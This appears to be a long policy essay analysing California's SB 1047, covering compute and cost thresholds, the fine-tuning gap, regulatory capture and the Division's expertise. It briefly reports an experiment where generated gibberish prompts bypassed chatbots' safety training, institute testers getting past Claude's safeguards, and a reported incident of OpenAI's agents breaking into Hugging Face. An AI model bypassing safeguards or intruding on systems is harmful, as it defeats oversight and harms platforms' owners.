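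In June, Ball took the Attorney General into account. In his story, the official or the Attorney General may write the letter, and the Attorney General's suit is the last step before the reward. California elects its Attorney General, who would feel much the same pressure from the unions as legislators do. A judge is a better safeguard, and would probably have thrown out a suit about home schooling under a law on bioweapons. But a company under investigation has to pay its lawyers even if the suit would fail, and might change its product to end the investigation. California law also lets the heads of state departments subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction, so the Division could perhaps have obtained documents through the director of the Department of Technology.

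Administrative procedure offered stronger protection, at least against formal expansion. California agencies must publish a draft of any general binding rule, take comments for at least 45 days and answer them. The Office of Administrative Law then checks whether a statute authorises the rule. These requirements would probably have applied to the Division, in which case a rule on AI tutoring would have failed. The requirements would have done little to prevent the kind of informal pressure Ball described.

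Mowshowitz conceded more than Calvin did. He listed the possibility that the bill's requirements would be "expanded in ways that are unwise" among its real downsides. Where the drafting was flawed, he relied partly on "a flexible good regulator" to apply it sensibly, and Ball's whole objection was to depending on such a regulator. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticized Mowshowitz's analysis for "a naivete about legal processes and history".

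Another reply was that opponents might get a worse law without the Division. Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* in August that legislators would write a new law after a serious accident, and that opponents of SB 1047 would like that law much less. One of Ball's readers had already argued that after a scandal, an existing office might overreach a little to be seen to act, but politicians without one would pass something broader in a panic. Ball answered that there were "much lower cost ways" to prepare than a permanent agency.

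The reader had a point, because the Legislature can regulate AI in schools whether or not the Division exists, and even in Ball's story it has to vote for the wider powers. The Division would have made abuse easier by adding confidential files and a staff with a stake in the outcome, but it would not have been the main cause.

Labenz suggested that the law could expire after about 36 months, so that legislators would have to reconsider it. Calvin thought that flexible terms such as "reasonable" would keep the bill up to date and that later statutes could revise it. An expiry date would have addressed the mission-creep argument more directly than another definition of harm. It might also have made the Division's staff more eager to please legislators as the date approached.

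Safety advocates, rather than threatened professions, applied some pressure to widen the Division's remit that spring. The Future of Life Institute asked legislators to remove the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models, but the threshold stayed in the bill.

### A California test: the Privacy Protection Agency

While legislators debated SB 1047, the California Privacy Protection Agency, another new state office, was deciding how far its mandate reached. Voters had created the agency in 2020 through Proposition 24, which required it to write rules on automated decision-making. By March 2024 it had published drafts, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted their definition of AI in its analysis of SB 1047.

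Besides decisions such as whom to hire or lend to, the drafts covered some targeted advertising, the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and the use of personal data to train certain AI systems. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and sat on the agency's board, thought this went too far and in November 2024 voted against starting the formal process. Legislators and then Newsom urged the agency to pull back, while unions and privacy groups wanted broad rules. In May 2025 the board removed targeted advertising, cut back the provisions on profiling and AI training, and limited the rules on automated decisions to technology that wholly or largely replaces human judgement. It adopted the narrower version that July.

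The case supports part of Ball's argument. A young agency interpreted a loose mandate broadly, as organised labour and others wanted. Most of the expansion did not survive public comment and political pressure, but businesses spent more than a year without knowing what the rules would be. Proposition 24 had also required the agency to regulate automated decisions, whereas nothing in SB 1047 required the Division to regulate schools or jobs.

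The privacy agency was much stronger than the Division would have been. It makes binding rules and can fine companies itself, and Proposition 24 guaranteed it a minimum budget and limited the Legislature's power to amend the law. If critics could push back an agency with that much protection, they could probably have done the same to the Division. One of Ball's readers pointed out that the technology industry would have lobbied hard against any expansion.

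Ball's essays, Chau's article and CalChamber's April statement do not mention the privacy agency. A reader of Ball's essay made a more local comparison than the nuclear one, to the California Environmental Quality Act. In 2023 an appeals court ruled under that law that the University of California had to study noise from student parties before building housing in Berkeley, but the Legislature overrode the decision within months. The environmental law had grown largely through lawsuits by residents and private groups, while SB 1047 left enforcement of its safety duties to the Attorney General.

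## June 2024: power to change the compute thresholds

The June amendments that made the Division's guidance advisory also let it change how much training compute brought a model under the bill. For newly trained models, this power was greatly limited because the Division could not change the minimum cost of $100 million. Until August, however, the bill set no minimum cost for models made by further training an existing one, so for those models the fear that the Division would use the power to expand its own reach had some basis in the text.

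### Coverage before June

The February draft gave the Division no role in deciding which models the bill covered. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Industry practice and standards bodies would have settled what that meant. Another clause added models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability". In Hyperdimensional, Ball called this clause baffling because the bill defined neither the benchmark threshold nor what the capability had to be similar to.

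Ball's main objection was that the performance test would cover start-ups. He wrote that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that almost every week one of them matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters.

The objection grows stronger with time, because the bill's performance standard stayed fixed at 2024. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $140 million, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year. A developer could then match the 2024 standard for about $47 million in 2025, $16 million in 2026 and less than $2 million in 2028. By then the bill would have covered many small firms whose models were far behind the leading ones.

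The performance test stayed in the bill through the spring, slightly reworded, until the California Legislature's text of 5 June deleted it and added the cost floor. A model now had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. The cost was to be calculated from the average market price of renting the computing power, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A start-up whose investors gave it free chips would therefore have had to count them at the market price, as would Google, which makes its own. From 2026 the $100 million would have risen with inflation.

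The 5 June text still gave the Division only a minor role in deciding which models the bill covered. It required the Division to issue guidance by July 2026 on "information relevant to determining" whether a model fell under the bill. This guidance could have helped developers apply the bill's definition of a covered model without changing it.

### The committee's amendment

In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two opposite reasons for making the threshold adjustable. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, and thought it possible but unlikely that one of them could cause a catastrophe. With better data and designs, however, a 10^25 model might one day be dangerous, and the European Union's AI Act already used a 10^25 threshold. Alternatively,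 10^26 models might prove harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed. In that case, a higher threshold would also keep the Division from being overwhelmed.

The amended text required the Division to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating two compute thresholds, one for newly trained models and one for models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. The new thresholds had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The Division also had to set them to identify the models posing "the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed.

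In choosing the numbers, the Division also had to consider the compute used to train covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies, government bodies and open-source developers. If the Division adopted nothing by the deadline, the figures legislators had written into the bill stayed in force.

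A company could have gone to court to challenge a regulation that ignored these conditions. The new thresholds had to be set by regulation, so the state's rules on public notice and comment would certainly have applied too. The technology-law blog Inside Global Tech noted that the US Commerce Department already had a similar power to adjust the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

One change of wording favored lower thresholds, perhaps by accident. Under the earlier duty to issue guidance, the Division had to consider the compute used to train covered models both with and without hazardous capabilities. The June version dropped the harmless models from the listed factors, even though harmless large models were the committee's own reason for raising the threshold. The Division could still have relied on scientific literature about them. The first listed factor also left out dangerous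 models below the threshold, which would have been the best evidence for lowering it.

### The first Board of Frontier Models

The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, which made the Division's existing duty to accredit auditors more important. It wrote that, with this duty and the power over thresholds, the Division would determine "which entities are subject to the provisions of this bill" and "how strictly to enforce compliance". The committee supported the bill, but its description is close to what the bill's opponents feared.

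The second half of the description was exaggerated, because enforcement still lay with the Attorney General and the courts. The Division would have influenced strictness only by choosing who could audit. The 3 July version of the bill dropped this accreditation role and left the Division to issue guidance on how to conduct an audit, but it kept the Division's power over thresholds.

The committee created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division. From January 2026 the Board would have had five members. The Governor would have appointed three, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one member each, from any background. The Governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the Board's administration, subject to Senate confirmation,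 and dismissed that officer at will. The same amendments moved the Division from the Department of Technology to GovOps.

The committee hoped a mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". It put the Division under the Board's "direct supervision", but the text did not require the Board to vote on a new threshold before it took effect. In August, legislators added a requirement that the Board approve new thresholds.

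### What the Division could change for new models

Let C be the number of operations used to train a model, T the compute threshold and p the market price of one operation. The June text covered a newly trained model only if

C > T and pC > $100 million.

Dividing the second condition by p shows that C must also exceed $100 million / p. Both conditions hold only when C exceeds the larger of the two figures:

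C > max(T, $100 million / p).

The Division would have set the compute threshold, T, and the market would have set the price of compute, p. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

If a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour in actual training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. That run costs about $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and $69 million at $1. The table shows the smallest model the bill would have covered at several prices, for three values of T the Division might have chosen.

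| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute that $100 million buys | Coverage starts at, if T = 10^25 | Coverage starts at, if T = 10^26 | Coverage starts at, if T = 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
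| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 | 10^27 |

Suppose the Division had followed the European Union in 2027 and cut the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. With chips renting at $2 an hour, the effective threshold would have fallen only from 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The cut would have newly covered only developers spending between $100 million and $139 million on computing for a single model. It would have had no effect once the rent fell below $1.44 an hour, which would have happened within a year if rents fell by 30 per cent a year from $2.

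Raising T, by contrast, would have had a large effect at every price in the table. At $2 an hour, raising it to 10^27 would have exempted every developer spending between $139 million and $1.39 billion on a model. The Division therefore had broad power to exempt new models but only a narrow, shrinking power to include them.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, spent $150 million on computing. On these assumptions, it paid about $1.08 per chip-hour, and $100 million would buy 1.33 × 10^26 operations at that price. Alder was already covered, so a lower compute threshold would not have affected it. A competitor training a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the same price would have spent $90 million and had no duties under the bill, whatever the Division did. If rents fell by more than a third, another company could have repeated Alder's training run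 for less than $100 million without being covered.

The main uncertainty was the price of compute. The same chip rents for very different prices under a long contract and by the hour on demand, and the bill left it to the developer to reasonably assess the average. A company near the threshold had an incentive to choose a low figure. The Attorney General could have disputed that figure, but the bill did not let the Division set the price by regulation.

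The committee kept the cost floor, but wrote that the Legislature might have to change it if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. In August the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, assured reporters in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that there would "always be a $100 million monetary threshold". Ball's February objection about start-ups no longer applied to companies that trained their own models from scratch.

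### The gap for fine-tuned models

The June and July texts set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and took on the duties of its developer. From 2027 the Division could set that number, and the text set no minimum dollar cost to go with it.

The initial fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would not have affected small firms, because reaching it would have cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, on the same assumptions as before. But if the Division had cut the threshold to 10^22 operations, a company or university laboratory could have become the developer of a covered model by spending about $14,000 on fine-tuning. The committee had assured readers that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train. The original model would still have cost that much, but whoever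 fine-tuned it could have spent far less.

The committee's own argument supported a lower fine-tuning threshold. The committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). It also cited OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data, whereas the bill set the fine-tuning threshold at 30 per cent of the threshold for a new model. The committee saw "a clear disconnect", and expected evidence to emerge on how much fine-tuning would be enough to make a safe model unsafe.

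Taken literally, the comparison implies an absurdly low threshold. If fine-tuning takes as much compute per token as the original training, and GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations, then 200,000 tokens need about 1.5 × 10^17. The assumed chip would finish in six minutes, at a cost of about 20 cents. Changing a model's behaviour is also very different from giving it a new ability to build weapons. No sensible official would have set the threshold that low, and the duty to target the greatest risks would have been an obstacle. Still, much of the academic and start-up work on open models falls in the wide range between 20 cents and $42 million.

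Moving this threshold would have changed who was responsible for some fine-tuned models as well as the amount of regulation. Below the threshold, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer had to take reasonable safeguards against the harm it might cause. Above it, that responsibility passed to whoever had done the fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold would have reduced the burden on companies that released open models and increased it for the start-ups that adapted them. The committee reasonably doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original compute.

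Under the 5 June text, a fine-tuned copy stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original model's compute. For a model of 10^26 operations, the old and new rules gave similar results. For one of 10^27, the old rule required 2.5 × 10^26 operations and the new one only 3 × 10^25, or 3 per cent. As models grew, even an unchanged threshold would have covered people whose fine-tuning used a smaller share of the original compute.

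Chamber of Progress had a different complaint about derivatives, telling the committee that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and anything built on them, which would lead fewer companies to train their own models. The complaint had some merit while the performance test could bring a newcomer's cheaply trained model under the bill. Once the cost floor was in place, a newcomer that spent less than $100 million had no duties either.

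The power over fine-tuning fits the theory of mission creep better than any other clause in the bill. An office that charged fees and received documents from only a handful of companies could have gained many more filers by lowering one threshold, without asking the Legislature. Open-source developers across the state would probably have objected during the comment period. The cost floor made lowering the threshold pointless for new models, but the July text had no equivalent for fine-tuned ones.

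Legislators closed the gap in August. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, covers a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so officials could have cut the effective threshold to about a quarter of its original level at most. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described the $10 million as permanent and said no agency could change it. It also said that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, which mattered to people who download open models without knowing how much fine-tuning others have already done.

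The repair was untidy because the drafters also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative. On one literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than that was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, though a court would probably have read the clause according to its purpose. The August text also replaced "the greatest risk" with "significant risk", which gave whoever set the thresholds a looser standard. Anthropic had proposed that officials should only be able to raise the thresholds, which would have made little difference to new models but would have protected people who fine-tuned them.

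### How well 10^26 lasted

The Future of Life Institute told reporters in August 2024 that no available model reached the compute threshold, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) expected the next generation of leading models to reach it. The committee had considered that smaller models might become dangerous and that models above the threshold might prove harmless.

The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote, in a note reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Anthropic had contacted him about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its main models at the time. The company told him that it would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. SB 1047 would not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its training compute and cost were both too low.

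Many later models were still below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had used less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and said that outside estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high.

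In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" in the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26, and guessed that one had used about 3 × 10^26. The figures also come from a single company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Even so, if several of the year's leading models were below the threshold, 10^26 no longer marks the frontier.

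Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. His example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He said the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the threshold. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for the models of large developers, although McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

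The Division could not have made that change under SB 1047. At $2 an hour, the computing for a 2026 model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the old threshold, costs about $69 million. The committee's cost floor would have kept that model outside the bill even if the Division had cut T to 10^25 on its first day. Critics had reason to fear only one use of the power, lowering the threshold, and the cost floor would have blocked it almost completely, although a leading developer was asking for a lower threshold by 2026.

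A free-market critic could answer that the cost floor worked as intended, since it existed to keep cheap models out of the bill, and that cheaper good models were a welcome development. But the floor was meant to protect small firms, and Anthropic is not one. In 2024, training cost was a reasonable guide to a developer's size because leading models were expensive and only rich companies could build them. It became a poor guide once a rich company could build a leading model for less. A condition based on the developer's size, as in Anthropic's proposal, would protect start-ups without exempting large companies that train models cheaply.

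The February draft's performance test would probably have covered these 2026 models, since they were surely at least as good as a 10^26 model of 2024. It would also have covered many minor ones. Ball's criticism of that test was correct, but the cost floor that replaced it made the opposite error of covering too few models.

Researchers disagree about how quickly better algorithms make a compute threshold useless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a comment from someone at the independent evaluator METR that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains rather than additional compute. If so, any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discussed a complication, which is that many new methods help little in small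 training runs but much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that switches on only part of the model at a time makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. When progress comes from such methods, companies with large amounts of compute gain the most, and compute remains a useful sign of who is ahead.

Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer would now need 10^26 operations to match that model, and a threshold meant to catch models of that ability would have to fall by two-thirds within about a year.

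Better measures than compute exist, but they also have faults. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game. Such a limit would also ignore reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would push companies to do more of their training there. Developers can at least estimate compute before training, when SB 1047's duties began.

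The record since 2024 therefore counts against a threshold that can be changed only by a new law, though it does not show that an annual regulation was the best alternative. A developer planning a long training run needs to know which rules will apply when it ends. The July text used the price of compute at the start of training but did not settle which year's threshold governed a run that began in November and finished in February. If the threshold had been cut, this uncertainty would have mattered to few developers of new models because of the cost floor. Applying the threshold in force at the start of training to the whole run would have removed the problem for all developers.

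## Summer 2024: whether the Division would have the expertise, and who would control it

The Division would need technical judgement to write guidance on catastrophic risk and set compute thresholds, and in 2024 many of the people with that judgement worked for the companies it would oversee. Some critics concluded that the Division would know too little to make good decisions. Others expected that whoever supplied its knowledge would control it. These objections are connected because the obvious ways for a small office to learn about AI, such as hiring from the companies and meeting their engineers in private, also give the companies influence over it.

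### The argument from dispersed knowledge

Hayek's argument, applied to the Division, starts from the fact that nobody in 2024 had a settled method for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Engineers at a few companies were developing one by trial and error and revising it with each new model. The Division would have followed this work mainly through paperwork, including an annual certificate, so its standards would have lagged behind the best practice. If every company had to follow those standards, nobody would be trying anything different, and the Division would have had no way to learn that another method worked better.

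The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis offers some support for the first step. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that the company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, partly by changing the training data. An official who saw only the finished model would not have known which changes worked.

But the companies did not have all the knowledge either. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultants' report that CalChamber published in August, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers automatically generated strings of gibberish that bypassed the safety training of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and several open models. The report uses the experiment to argue that no developer could vouch for its model's safety. The experiment also shows how quickly an official standard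 could have become outdated, since one written a year earlier would probably have told testers to try handwritten hostile prompts. Yet the discovery came from outside the leading companies, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047.

In his 1945 essay, Hayek allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might be the best judge of scientific knowledge. His argument was about knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are sailing half empty. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious requires something close to scientific knowledge, and a public office could write a good test. Knowing how a company should arrange its staff and passwords to prevent theft of the model is closer to the shipper's knowledge, and the bill mostly left such matters to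 the developer's own safety and security protocol.

Hayek also argued that prices coordinate people in a way a central office could not. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. No price works this way for the harms SB 1047 covers, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer. His argument is a reason to expect the Division to make mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect the market to do better on this problem.

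From late June, the bill no longer required developers to follow the Division's guidance, so a mistaken standard would have harmed them much less. Anthropic was still objecting that summer that state agencies lacked experience with frontier models.

### Staff and cost

In May the Senate Appropriations Committee published an estimate of the Division's size. The Department of Technology, which would then have housed the Division, expected to need 26 positions, two of them temporary posts to set up the office. It estimated a one-time cost of over $7 million to recruit and retain staff and consultants, and over $9 million a year after that. These figures also covered the CalCompute public cluster, so the Division alone would have been smaller. Ball's guess of two dozen "LLM police" was about right as an upper limit.

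The Department acknowledged that it lacked the necessary skills. It wanted money for outside consultants in the short term and a recruitment strategy to attract and keep people who knew about AI. On 16 May the committee adopted amendments that deleted several of the Division's duties, and its revised analysis replaced the dollar figures with the word "significant".

The budget appears to have been less of an obstacle than critics might suppose. The $9 million, which also had to cover consultants, comes to $375,000 for each of the 24 permanent posts. Encina Advisors reported that the average wage in 2023 was $215,968 in the Californian industry class that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. If benefits and overheads add 50%, 24 people at that wage would cost about $7.8 million, leaving about $1.2 million for consultants.

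The average is misleading, though, because the class covers 111,259 people in most kinds of scientific and engineering research. Leading AI companies were advertising research jobs in 2024 at base salaries of $300,000 or more, not counting shares. California also pays most state employees on fixed scales, so a manager could not simply match an outside offer, even with money in the budget. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Washington Post report that nearly 70 per cent of people with doctorates in AI went into private industry, compared with 21 per cent two decades earlier. In the same article, Fei-Fei Li, who later opposed the bill, said the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent".

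The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that because proper oversight would require technical sophistication, reliance on independent audits "may be critical", along with a focus on building up the Division's resources. The committee thereby conceded part of the critics' point. Audits reduce the number of experts the state must employ, but someone still has to judge whether the auditors are competent. Developers would also have chosen and paid their own auditors, giving the auditors a reason to please them.

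The July text removed the Division's duty to accredit auditors and left it to write guidance on good auditing, which a small staff could more plausibly manage. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the idea of the Division, asked that it also provide or arrange expert witnesses for lawsuits, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

A stronger regulator would have cost much more. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. In a letter of the same date, the office described a provision for the state to advance up to $10 million if registration fees were too small to set up a commission. The Division's $9 million looks cheap beside these figures because its staff would mostly have read documents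 and written advice, with no power to demand access to a model and test it.

### What national institutes managed

Supporters could answer that governments had already begun to hire the kind of experts critics thought they could not recruit. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, more than the total staff planned for the Division. On 20 May, the day before the California Senate passed SB 1047, the British government announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco to recruit there.

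By 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which was high for the civil service but far below what leading companies paid. It still hired enough capable people to become a respected tester of models, which is good evidence against the claim that no government can hire experts. This is weaker evidence about California, because the British institute had roughly nine times the Division's budget and the prestige of a national project.

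The American institute's budget was closer to the Division's. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, about what the Department of Technology wanted for the Division and CalCompute. Unlike the Division, it belonged to NIST, a standards body with thousands of staff and a long record of technical work. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before release. They measured the model's skill at biology and hacking, and the American team got past its built-in safeguards in most attempts. So a public body with a budget of about this size could do useful technical work within a year, with help from a larger partner.

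That work depended on access that Anthropic gave voluntarily. Companies had some reason to co-operate with an institute that offered free expert testing and could not punish them. The Division would have advised the Attorney General on whom to sue, so engineers might have told it less than they told the British institute, even though the law would have entitled it to more documents.

National institutes also depend on the government of the day, which can change the purpose of their tests. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to give more weight to national security and to helping American industry, though its experts could still test models.

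### Control by the large developers

Stigler's theory predicts that the companies with the most at stake will come to control their regulator. To control the Division, the large developers would have needed a way to influence it and enough to gain from doing so to justify the effort.

The February text gave the regulated companies several ways to influence the Division. It required the Division to hold confidential forums where developers could share safety practices. These forums would probably have been its best source of technical knowledge, but they would also have put its staff in private meetings with only the companies they regulated. Official guidance included the practices of developers of comparable models, so the leading developers' existing practices could become requirements for everyone. Wiener said the bill's duties followed "responsible best practices pioneered by leading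 developers". He meant this as reassurance, but a free-market critic could read it as a description of incumbents writing rules for newcomers.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, also warned about private donations to CalCompute. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the money would probably come from the large companies the bill would regulate, and that this could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". Before the June amendments separated the two, the bill put the Department of Technology in charge of both CalCompute and the Division.

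By June the Division's list of duties no longer included the forums, advising the Legislature on AI bills, or monitoring markets. The last two had supported the fear of mission creep. Removing the forums closed a route to capture but also deprived the Division of a way to learn. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then gave the AI industry one of the five seats on the new Board of Frontier Models. That member could not have decided anything alone, but might have been the best informed on the board and would have helped supervise staff who lacked the same experience.

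How the companies would probably use the influence is less clear. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 gave the largest companies "an unfair advantage", and quoted a group called Freedom with AI, which called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models. Both were talking about the bill as a whole, and Chamber of Progress based its complaint on the lighter treatment of derivative models, which the Division did not control. Chamber of Progress is also an unlikely source of this complaint, since large technology companies help to fund it.

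The Division could have affected competition through the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose its guidance copied the richest developer's testing methods, and following them cost $6 million per model, whatever the model's size. Alder, spending $150 million on computing, would pay 4 per cent extra, while a rival spending $1.5 billion would pay 0.4 per cent extra. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and a firm can profit from such a rule even though it must also obey it.

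The cost floor limited the effect. Once the bill excluded new models costing less than $100 million, the extra charge in this example could never exceed 6 per cent of a new model's computing cost, and most start-ups would have paid nothing. The charge would have put well-funded challengers trying to join the leaders at a disadvantage, along with anyone who did enough fine-tuning to count as a developer.

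Control over the compute thresholds would also have done little to help incumbents against smaller rivals, at least for new models. Raising a threshold would have exempted smaller models first, so the Division could not have exempted the largest companies without also exempting everyone below them. Lowering it would have burdened smaller rivals, but the bill's cost floor would mostly have prevented that. An industry that controlled the Division would probably have asked for a higher threshold and undemanding guidance, which would have reduced protection for the public but benefited smaller competitors as well as the leaders.

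The companies' behaviour in 2024 also fits badly with the idea that they wanted the Division. Firms that expect to control a regulator usually welcome it, but in July the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed IBM as opposed to the bill, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having concerns.

This evidence is limited because companies sometimes come to like a regulator they once resisted. The standard American example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became U.S. Attorney General, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision and would lean further towards the railroads' view as it grew older. Google's opposition in July 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how its lobbyists might have viewed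 the Division by 2034.

### Control by safety advocates

Chau had the opposite worry, predicting in From the New World that the Division would impose fees on developers "while obstructing their research". He also pointed to the people behind the bill. The Center for AI Safety believed that AI might cause human extinction, and he wrote that its cause depended on technology donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

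Donors do not appoint officials, so Chau's prediction depended on people from the safety movement getting the jobs, and on those jobs carrying enough power to slow research.

The more plausible part of the argument is that people who strongly feared an AI catastrophe would have gotten the jobs. If the state could not match industry pay, many of its applicants would have had another reason to want the work, and that fear is one such reason. The US AI Safety Institute had already made a hire of this kind. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He was a respected researcher who had worked at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, and he had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover above 10 per cent.

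The June text made it harder for safety advocates to control the Division from the top. It created a five-member Board with no seat reserved for them. The Governor would have appointed one member each from open-source developers, industry and academia, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other two. Even with both of the legislative leaders' seats, safety advocates would have needed one of the Governor's for a majority. The academic seat was the most likely, since some leading academics shared their fears. Newsom, who vetoed the bill that September, would have made the Governor's first appointments. Earlier versions had no Board, so Chau's fear had a firmer basis in the version he was attacking.

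The prediction is weakest on the Division's power to obstruct research, since the Division could neither license models nor fine developers. When Chau wrote in May, hostile officials could still have done harm by issuing binding guidance that was expensive to follow. From late June, companies could have declined to follow the guidance, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that declining was unreasonable.

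Chau also uses the word "capture" oddly. Legislators would have created the Division to prevent catastrophes, so it would be unsurprising if it employed people who worry about them, just as a fire department employs people who worry about fires. In Stigler's sense, the staff would be captured only if they served their movement at the public's expense, for example by holding up models they had good reason to think safe. Whether cautious officials serve the public depends on how likely the catastrophes are, which is what Chau and the sponsors disagreed about in the first place.

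In July 2024 critics raised a possible conflict of interest involving a sponsor of the bill, which bore on who might advise the Division. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had helped to found Gray Swan, a company that sold safety testing for AI models. A law that required audits could enlarge its market, and the Division would have written the guidance for auditors. Hendrycks announced, before any audit could take place, that he was giving up his stake. The bill gave neither him nor his organisation any role in the Division.

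### Whether both predictions could be right

Chau warned in one sentence that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups" and hand control to "unelected decels". He did not explain how these predictions fit together. They are in some tension, because officials who wanted to slow AI would aim first at the largest models, which are the incumbents' main product.

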